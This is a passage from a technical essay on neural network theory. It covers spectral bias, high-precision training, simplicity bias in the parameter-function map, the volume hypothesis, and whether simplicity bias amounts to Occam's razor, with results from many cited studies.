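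Qi and colleagues compare these figures with a lower bound of two to seven neurons, but that bound is based only on the number of pieces, and networks that small could not match arbitrary targets. It is fairer to compare them with a network we can construct explicitly. Sixteen neurons in the first layer can place the bends of any target with 16 pieces, and the later layers only need to pass the result on. Three layers of 16 neurons (48 in total) are therefore enough for 16 pieces, and three layers of 32 (96 in total) are enough for 32. Training needed about three times as many neurons as this for 16 pieces, and failed with twice as many for 32. There were only three runs per size, and longer training might have helped.

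Starting from a better position makes a large difference. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, build each layer around a triangle function whose peak training can move. The network then keeps $2^D$ pieces with $D$ layers, and its output is a sum of sawtooths like the one Yarotsky used for $x^2$. After a first phase of training under this constraint, all the weights can move freely. For $x^3$ on $[0,1]$ and five layers of four neurons, the best of 30 runs had these errors:

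| Start of training | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Standard random weights | 0.0046 |
| Triangle weights, free from the start | 0.0009 |
| Triangle weights, constrained at first | 0.0003 |

Thirty-two equal pieces allow an error of about 0.00013, so the last network achieves most of what its depth makes possible. The construction directly handles only convex functions of one input, but sums or differences of several copies extend it to other functions. When Milkert and colleagues used it in the final layers of an ImageNet classifier, the network learned faster than the ordinary classifier early on but ended with about the same accuracy.

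### Spectral bias

Trained networks tend to fit slow variations in a target function before fast ones, a tendency called spectral bias. Rahaman and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained networks on sums of waves with ten different frequencies. The networks learned the slowest waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest.

In lazy training, the error in higher-frequency waves shrinks more slowly because the tangent kernel has smaller eigenvalues for them. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) finds that learning time for shallow networks grows with the square of the frequency. Larger steps don't solve this. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error in a wave with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so the error in the lowest-frequency wave, which has the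 largest eigenvalue, grows if its $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2.

Spectral bias can be useful when the labels are noisy. Chen and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 32 neurons on 64 points from a curve with eight bends, plus random noise. The network fitted the curve first. It then took about as long to fit the noise as a network trained on the noise alone, so stopping early would have kept much of the noise out of the fit.

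The kernel explanation of spectral bias has been proved only in special cases, but the bias itself is more general. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found it in image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the learned function's frequencies overall but lower them near the examples. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) describes the same bias under current optimisers, including AdamW and Muon, with high-frequency components lagging by orders of magnitude.

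### Training towards machine precision

Few applications need more than a few correct digits. Identifying an exact formula from data is an exception, because a small difference in loss can decide between candidates (Michaud, Liu and Tegmark, *Precision Machine Learning*, 2022). Solving differential equations is another. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) notes that ordinary numerical methods were still more precise than machine learning even on simple equations, and finds that standard transformer training stalls on numerical tasks too.

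A network that has nearly fitted its target is left with an error that is both small and rapidly oscillating. Wang and Lai (2023), in *Multi-stage Neural Networks*, train a second network on this error:

1. Train a network $u_0$ on the target $u$ and compute the remaining error $e = u - u_0$.
2. Divide $e$ by its root-mean-square size $\epsilon$, so that the new target has an ordinary size.
3. Stretch the input scale to suit the fast oscillations, and train a second network $u_1$ on $e/\epsilon$.
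4. Use $u_0 + \epsilon u_1$ as the approximation, and repeat if necessary.

The stretching works around spectral bias. Multiplying the input by 30 turns an error that oscillates 30 times on the original interval into one that oscillates once per unit. In an example with one input, the mean squared error of a single network levelled off at around $10^{-8}$, a typical error of $10^{-4}$. Two stages reduced the typical error to about $10^{-7}$, the limit of single precision. The two networks had about 2,400 weights in total, fewer than the single network. *Spectrum-Informed Multistage Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the method reaches about $10^{-16}$ for one input in double precision.

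Unless the error has some special structure, the number of points needed to sample it in the second stage grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An error that oscillates 30 times along each of ten inputs needs about $60^{10}$, or $6 \times 10^{17}$, points.

### Better optimisers and other architectures

We can also change the optimiser's steps instead of the target. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on the training examples with respect to its weights, so that the tangent kernel is $JJ^{\mathsf T}$. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) describes many optimisers as replacing this kernel with a multiple of $JM^{-1}J^{\mathsf T}$, where the matrix $M$ depends on the optimiser. For gradient descent, $M$ is the identity matrix, and for Adam it is a diagonal matrix.

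The damped Gauss–Newton method uses $M = J^{\mathsf T}J + \mu I$ with a small $\mu$. This changes each eigenvalue $\lambda$ to $\lambda/(\lambda + \mu)$, which is close to 1 whenever $\lambda$ is much larger than $\mu$. Suppose $\mu = 10^{-6}$, a slow wave has $\lambda = 1$ and a wave 30 times as fast has $\lambda = 1/900$. If the network were exactly linear in its weights, one full step would remove at least 99.9% of the error in both.

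The drawback is that $M$ has $P^2$ entries for $P$ weights, which takes 0.8 gigabytes in double precision for 10,000 weights but means storing $10^{18}$ numbers for a billion. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025) uses the full matrix for networks with at most tens of thousands of weights. The largest residual fell to around $10^{-8}$ within 50,000 iterations, or about three hours on one A100 GPU, and a second training stage reduced it further. The residual measures how well the network satisfies a differential equation, not how far it is from the exact solution.

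Approximations to second-order methods that need less computation can also help, but the gain depends on the architecture. In *RepNN* (2026), replacing Adam with the optimiser SOAP cut the test error of a modified deep operator network from 0.0149 to 0.0015 on a problem with rapid oscillations. The same change reduced the error of a Fourier neural operator only from 0.0277 to 0.0247.

Fitting the high-frequency parts of a function quickly is a disadvantage when those parts are mostly noise. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that Gauss–Newton and a related method can generalise poorly, and suggests that they do so because they keep training close to the lazy regime. In its experiments, switching to a first-order method after the initial phase of training restored generalisation.

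Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace the single weight on each connection of a standard network with an adjustable function of one variable, usually a spline (a curve made of polynomial pieces), and the neurons just add. The idea comes from Kolmogorov's superposition theorem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a few smooth splines will be enough, because the functions it requires can be very rough. With five-piece cubic splines, each connection also needs eight weights, so a layer with 20 inputs and 20 outputs has 3,200 weights instead of about 400. Mukherjee and Talukdar wrote in 2026 that there was still no definitive answer on how the two designs compare in approximation rates and parameter efficiency.

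### What scaling laws show

Large language models have no known target function to compare with, but developers can measure their loss on new text. This loss falls roughly as a power of the model's size, the amount of data and the computation used for training. These regularities are called scaling laws.

A trained model's loss gives an upper bound on approximation error for one target, the distribution of the text, because the architecture's best weights must do at least as well as the ones training found. But we can't tell from the loss alone how close the model is to the target. The loss is the sum of the text's own unpredictability and the model's distance from the true probabilities. A model with a loss of 2.0 is nearly perfect if the text's unpredictability is 1.9, but still has a lot to learn if the unpredictability is 1.5. Researchers estimate this unpredictability by extrapolating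 the same curves.

A falling curve also combines all three sources of error when larger models train on more data for longer. Its exponent doesn't identify a class of functions either. Approximation theory predicts a power law for a smooth target, with an exponent that depends on the smoothness and the number of inputs, but a model that only stored facts could also produce a power law. Suppose the $k$-th most common fact comes up with probability proportional to $k^{-1.1}$. A model that stores the $m$ most common facts then fails on about $m^{-0.1}$ of the questions, so storing ten times as many facts removes about a fifth of the failures.

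Near-universality concerns the worst target in a class, while a scaling law describes the average loss over inputs for a single target. An error confined to one input in a million barely changes that average. Steady progress on text is also no evidence that gradient descent could train the same architecture to compute an arbitrary 60-bit parity. To test near-universality, we would have to train one architecture separately on many targets from a stated class, including unfavourable ones, and record the largest error.

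## Which functions do networks tend to produce?

Near-universality requires only that each function in a class have at least one suitable weight setting, however rare such settings are. If one function takes up a billion times as much of the weight space as another, training from random weights may be far more likely to end at the first.

A Boolean function of seven inputs gives a yes-or-no answer for each of the $2^7 = 128$ combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs, so there are $2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$ such functions. A lookup table with one weight per combination, which returns yes wherever that weight is positive, can compute any of them. If we draw the weights independently at random, with either sign equally likely, every function has the same probability, $2^{-128}$. The table cannot generalise, because fitting 64 examples fixes the signs of 64 weights and leaves the other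 64 answers to chance.

A neural network can compute nearly all the same functions, but with very unequal probabilities.

### Measuring each function's share

The parameter-function map takes weights to functions, so drawing the weights at random gives every function a probability. We can calculate these probabilities exactly for a single neuron. Suppose the two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each $1$ or $-1$, the neuron returns yes when $b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > 0$, and we draw all three weights uniformly between $-1$ and $1$.

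With probability $1/6$, $|b|$ is larger than $|w_1| + |w_2|$, and the output is the same for every input pair. The two constant functions therefore have probability $1/12$ each. The three weights are interchangeable, so the four functions that copy or reverse a single input also have probability $1/12$ each. The remaining probability of $1/2$ is split equally among eight functions, including AND and OR, for which one input pair gives a different output from the other three. Each of these has probability $1/16$. Exclusive-or (the parity of two inputs) and its opposite have probability zero, because one neuron cannot compute them.

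Larger networks require sampling. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew up to ten billion random weight settings for a network with seven Boolean inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, and counted how often each function came up. The $r$-th most common function had a probability of about

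$$\frac{1}{\ln(2^{128})\,r} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

About 1% of all weight settings therefore compute the most common function. If the formula holds for every function, the rarest has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-41}$, and half of all weight settings compute one of $2^{64}$ functions, about five in every $10^{20}$ possible functions. Most of this range is extrapolation, since ten billion samples provide little information about probabilities below $10^{-10}$.

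The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns in the 128 answers, read in order. The tendency of random weights to give simple functions is one meaning of "simplicity bias". An elementary reason to expect it is that if fixing $k$ bits of the weights determines the function, whatever the other bits are, that function has a share of at least $2^{-k}$. A function that appears only when every weight is right has a far smaller share.

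The theory behind the experiment gives an upper bound on the probability of a function $f$, $P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $K(f)$ is the complexity of $f$ and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. Complex functions must therefore be rare, though simple ones may be too. The bound also doesn't prove that a given network is biased at all, so Valle Pérez and colleagues had to measure the bias.

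### The bias depends on the architecture

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) evaluated random networks of many designs on a grid of two-dimensional inputs. They measured the complexity of each resulting picture by the frequencies of the waves in it, the degrees of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

Random ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, at any depth and with weights of any size. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU network without biases only multiplies its output by a constant, so the function becomes no more complex. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and with the size of the weights. Large weights turn tanh into nearly a step function, and later layers combine these steps into finer patterns. Width did not affect complexity, but skip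 connections lowered it for every activation function, and multiplying neurons' outputs together raised it.

Only some network designs are biased towards simple functions. Teney and colleagues built a network that adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, with no frequency more likely than another. With random weights, it produces functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it useless in practice because it has no bias towards any level of complexity. They also found that designs biased towards complex functions can generalise better when the target is complex, as in modular arithmetic.

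### Weakening the bias

Testing whether simplicity bias matters for generalisation requires varying the bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did this by drawing the starting weights of tanh networks with a standard deviation $\sigma_w$ of 1 or 8. The networks were ten layers deep and 40 neurons wide, and the task used the same seven-input Boolean functions. They trained each network until it fitted 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested it on the other 64.

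When the target was simple, the networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ made many more mistakes. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. (Averaged over all possible targets, no learning method beats guessing on the inputs it has not seen.)

The networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ still had a strong simplicity bias in one sense, since their simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, so if each has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, together they have a probability proportional to

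$$2^K \cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this for $\sigma_w = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the functions at one level of complexity are together $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as likely as those at a level 100 bits lower, so even this slightly weaker bias lets complex functions take up most of the weight space.

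Changing $\sigma_w$ also changes where training starts, which could affect the result in other ways. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted the complexity of the trained functions from the random networks alone. They multiplied the probability of each complexity level by the chance that its best functions fit the training set. The predictions matched the trained networks well for both values of $\sigma_w$. On images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights also hurt generalisation, but those networks were too big for the same calculation.

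Training adds its own simplicity bias, such as spectral bias. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited images of one class so that their pixel averages and correlations matched those of another. Early in training, networks classified the edited images as the second class. Later they relied on finer structure and stopped making this mistake.

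### Architecture or gradient descent?

If simple functions take up most of the weight space, perhaps any method that fits the data will generalise. In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that several optimisers that use no gradients reached about the same test accuracy as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when there were few training examples. They explained this with the volume hypothesis: among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more volume than those that don't.

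The most direct test, "guess and check", is to draw random weights repeatedly and keep only those that make the network fit every training example. With two classes, a random function fits 16 examples once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion, so the method works only for tiny data sets.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison with a small convolutional network, 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and 2,000 fitted networks per method. When they drew each starting weight uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check reached 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights, SGD reached 96.3% and the accuracy of guess and check did not change.

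Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as every example is on the correct side of the boundary. The gradients then nearly vanish, and SGD stops close to the first solution it finds. Guess and check is unaffected because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network does not change which class it predicts. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, and training improved almost all of them.

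Widening the networks helped SGD but left guess and check about the same, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Adding layers always hurt guess and check, and it hurt SGD or made no difference, which points to the architecture. All of this is for at most 32 examples and two classes. (For matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, there is a proof of a different pattern, in which guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth.)

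Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*. They used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate how much of the weight space produces each combination of training loss and test performance. According to the summary in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), the most common networks with low training loss often generalised at least as well as networks carefully optimised with SGD, although in one example this advantage disappeared for wide networks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used much larger training sets than Peleg and Hein, and Pakman and colleagues suspected that this explained the disagreement.

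### Counting networks with 76,000 weights

Pakman and colleagues used networks in which every weight is either $1$ or $-1$. Their base model has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights, so there are $2^{75{,}958}$ possible networks. They wanted to know $g(A,Q)$, the number of networks that classify $A$ training images and $Q$ test images correctly. Guess and check would never finish, so they estimated $g$ with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics:

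1. Start with the estimate $g = 1$ for every pair $(A,Q)$, and with any network in the range of interest.
2. Flip a few weights, between three and nine in most runs, and compute the new pair $(A',Q')$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\, g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor $f$, which is $e \approx 2.718$ at first.
5. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace $f$ by its square root and continue, until $\ln f$ is at most $2^{-17}$.

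Without step 3, the walk would spend nearly all its time at the most common pairs. Dividing by $g$ cancels this, so the visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true counts. To save time, Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in parallel over overlapping ranges and restricted the search to networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a ten-percentage-point window. The longest run still took 645 hours.

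They then took the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image and compared it with the accuracy gradient descent reached. The table gives the results for the base model on MNIST (ten classes of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (ten classes of clothing).

| Data | Training images | Random network | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
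| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues also tested a deeper and a wider model, and trained every model with both full-batch gradient descent and SGD. All twelve gaps shrank as the data grew from 30 to 300 images. From 300 to 600 images, eight shrank and four grew. Three of those four grew by about a point or less, but the gap for the deeper model on MNIST with full-batch gradient descent rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

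The conclusion is less clear if we compare errors instead of accuracies. On MNIST, gradient descent made 42% fewer errors than the typical random network with 30 training images and 54% fewer with 600, so its advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, its advantage fell from 40% to 28%. The accuracy gap tends to shrink anyway as both methods approach 100%, so we would need larger training sets to tell whether random networks really catch up.

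Pakman and colleagues did not set out to model large-scale training. They stress that their networks are moderate in size and that binary weights differ from the continuous weights of ordinary networks. Unlike Peleg and Hein, they found that wider networks improved random sampling and deeper ones had mixed effects. They attribute this difference to the particular networks and data sets.

### Why a typical interpolating network can generalise

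We can prove that a randomly chosen interpolating network generalises if the target has a large enough share of the weight space. Suppose that the labels have no noise and that the target's share is $p$. Let a "bad" function be one that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A bad function fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. On average, then, the bad functions that fit the data take up at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of the weight space, while the target alone takes up $p$. So if we draw a network at random from those that fit,

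$$\text{probability that it is bad} \;\le\; \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^n}{p} \;\le\; \frac{e^{-\varepsilon n}}{p}.$$

If $p = 2^{-100}$, then with 739 examples the probability that the error exceeds 10% is less than 1%. The number of weights does not appear in the bound.

However, $p$ might be far smaller than $2^{-100}$. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo et al., 2024) gives a lower bound on $p$ for targets that a narrow "teacher" network can compute. Suppose the teacher and a larger network each have 100 inputs, one hidden layer and $b$ bits per weight. The teacher has 10 hidden neurons and 1,021 weights, while the larger network has 1,000 hidden neurons and 102,001 weights. The larger network computes the target whenever ten of its neurons match the teacher's and the other 990 have output weight zero. This fixes $1{,}021 + 990 = 2{,}011$ weights and leaves the rest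 free, so $p$ is at least $2^{-2{,}011b}$. The number of examples needed is then proportional to 2,011 rather than 102,001.

Label noise makes $p$ useless, because the target itself no longer fits the data. If 5% of labels are flipped at random, recording which ones takes about $0.29n$ bits, so we might hope that networks fitting all $n$ labels have a total share of roughly $2^{-0.29n}$. A bound of the same kind then limits the error on new noisy labels to about $1 - 2^{-0.29} \approx 18\%$, however large $n$ is. The difficult step is proving that the share is this large. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel et al., 2024) proves tempered overfitting for random interpolating networks with binary weights, and for the smallest networks that fit the data.

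These arguments apply to a random interpolating network, not to the network that gradient descent returns. Peleg and Hein found that gradient descent does better than random sampling on small data sets, but no theorem here guarantees that it always will.

### Is this Occam's razor?

Many researchers describe simplicity bias as a form of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that this description draws its credibility from an older result about a different kind of simplicity. Classical learning theory proves that if a class of functions is small enough (in the sense of VC dimension, for example), training error is close to test error for every function in the class, whatever the data look like. That theorem concerns the simplicity of the class, whereas explanations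 based on simplicity bias appeal to the simplicity of individual functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects the simplicity of individual functions to generalisation. They add that how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it.

Parity supports their point about language. It has a short description in English, "return yes if an odd number of inputs are yes", but a single neuron cannot compute even the two-input version, and gradient descent fails to learn the 60-input version.

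The bound above links a function's generalisation to its share of the weight space, and the proof doesn't use simplicity. Suppose we shuffle the 128 possible inputs with a fixed random permutation before feeding them to the Boolean network. Many of the functions with large shares now look like noise to us, but the bound still holds for them. So Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that calling a function simple proves nothing about how well it generalises.

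They argue that PAC-Bayes bounds, a related family of results, are useful only if the functions that fit the data have a high probability to begin with, which is an assumption about the problem. This argument seems too strong to me as a general dismissal, because we can check the assumption using the training data.

 Let $P(S)$ be the total share of weight settings that fit the training set $S$. The version that Valle Pérez and colleagues use states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over training sets of $n$ examples, the average error $\epsilon$ of a random interpolating network satisfies

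$$-\ln(1 - \epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{n-1}.$$

For a lookup table, $P(S) = 2^{-n}$, and the bound is slightly above 50%, no better than guessing. For a convolutional network and 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained a bound of 13.4%, against a measured error of 2.3%. This bound corresponds to $P(S) \approx 10^{-620}$, far larger than the lookup table's $10^{-3{,}010}$. For CIFAR-10 the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, and the measured error was 32.0%. The calculation also approximates $P(S)$ using infinitely wide networks and assumes that training picks among the interpolating weights nearly at random.

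Classical theory involves a similar check. A small class guarantees that training and test error are close, but we have to look at the training error to see whether both are low. Neither theory explains why the labels of real images have such a large share. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three possible answers: the world is simple, people collect and classify data in ways that create simple patterns, or particular kinds of data have structure that suits particular networks. They find the first unhelpful and leave the other two open.

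Even when a simple function fits the data well, it may be the wrong one. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds. A rule based on the background might take 100 bits, plus 0.2 bits per image for corrections, while a rule based on the bird itself might take 1,100 bits and need no corrections. The background rule then gives the shorter description for up to 5,000 images, but it misclassifies water birds standing on land. More data can also do harm, if complicated cues that hold only where the pictures were taken then shorten the total description. In their experiments with coloured and watermarked digits, trained networks switched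 between rules in the order that this model predicts.
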